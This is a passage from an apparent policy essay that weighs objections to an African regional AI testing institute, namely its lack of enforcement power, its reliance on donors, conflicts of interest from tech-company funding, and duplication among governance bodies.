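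Defenders of a regional institute can reply that testing does not require enforcement powers. In 2020, Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, helped laboratories in many countries learn to test for COVID-19, though it could not order them to do so. An AI institute could similarly publish its test questions and results and leave regulators to act on them. This is a good argument for language tests on public models, but a much weaker one for government systems, because a ministry that fears the result can refuse to take part.

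Dependence on donors is harder to avoid. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign office fund the Hub through a joint programme, which could end if either government's priorities changed. So far Britain has not used its funding to impose its domestic priorities on the Hub. It told its own institute not to focus on bias, but its foreign office helps pay for research on AI harms to women in Africa.

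Money from AI companies raises a more direct conflict of interest. Google worked with the Global Center on AI Governance to train African data protection authorities, and Meta worked with it on aligning AI governance across regions. Both companies make models that an African institute would need to test. The Center describes itself as independent, and nothing suggests that either company influenced its findings. Still, a testing institute would be more credible if it took no money from the companies it tested, or at least published all its results and let others repeat the tests. African governments could also pay for its core staff, though several would struggle to afford this.

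The last objection is that too many organisations are already competing for the same experts and donors. Munga describes a crowded field of global AI bodies with overlapping agendas. The UN's telecommunications agency added another in July 2026, a 40-member commission co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. A month earlier, a peacekeeping training centre in Ghana launched a Japanese-funded project on AI and cybersecurity governance across Africa (allAfrica's *Kaiptc Launches Continental Ai Cyber Security Project* (2026)). The Global Center, one of the Hub's two partners, also belongs to a Global South network of 15 organisations that aims to collect evidence of AI harms.

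Some duplication in testing is useful because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, but duplicate meetings are harder to justify. Eswatini's partners plan an AI safety summit for July 2027, and the AU strategy calls for an annual AI safety conference. If the organisers combined the two, they could spend more of the money on people to read the answers AI models give in tests.
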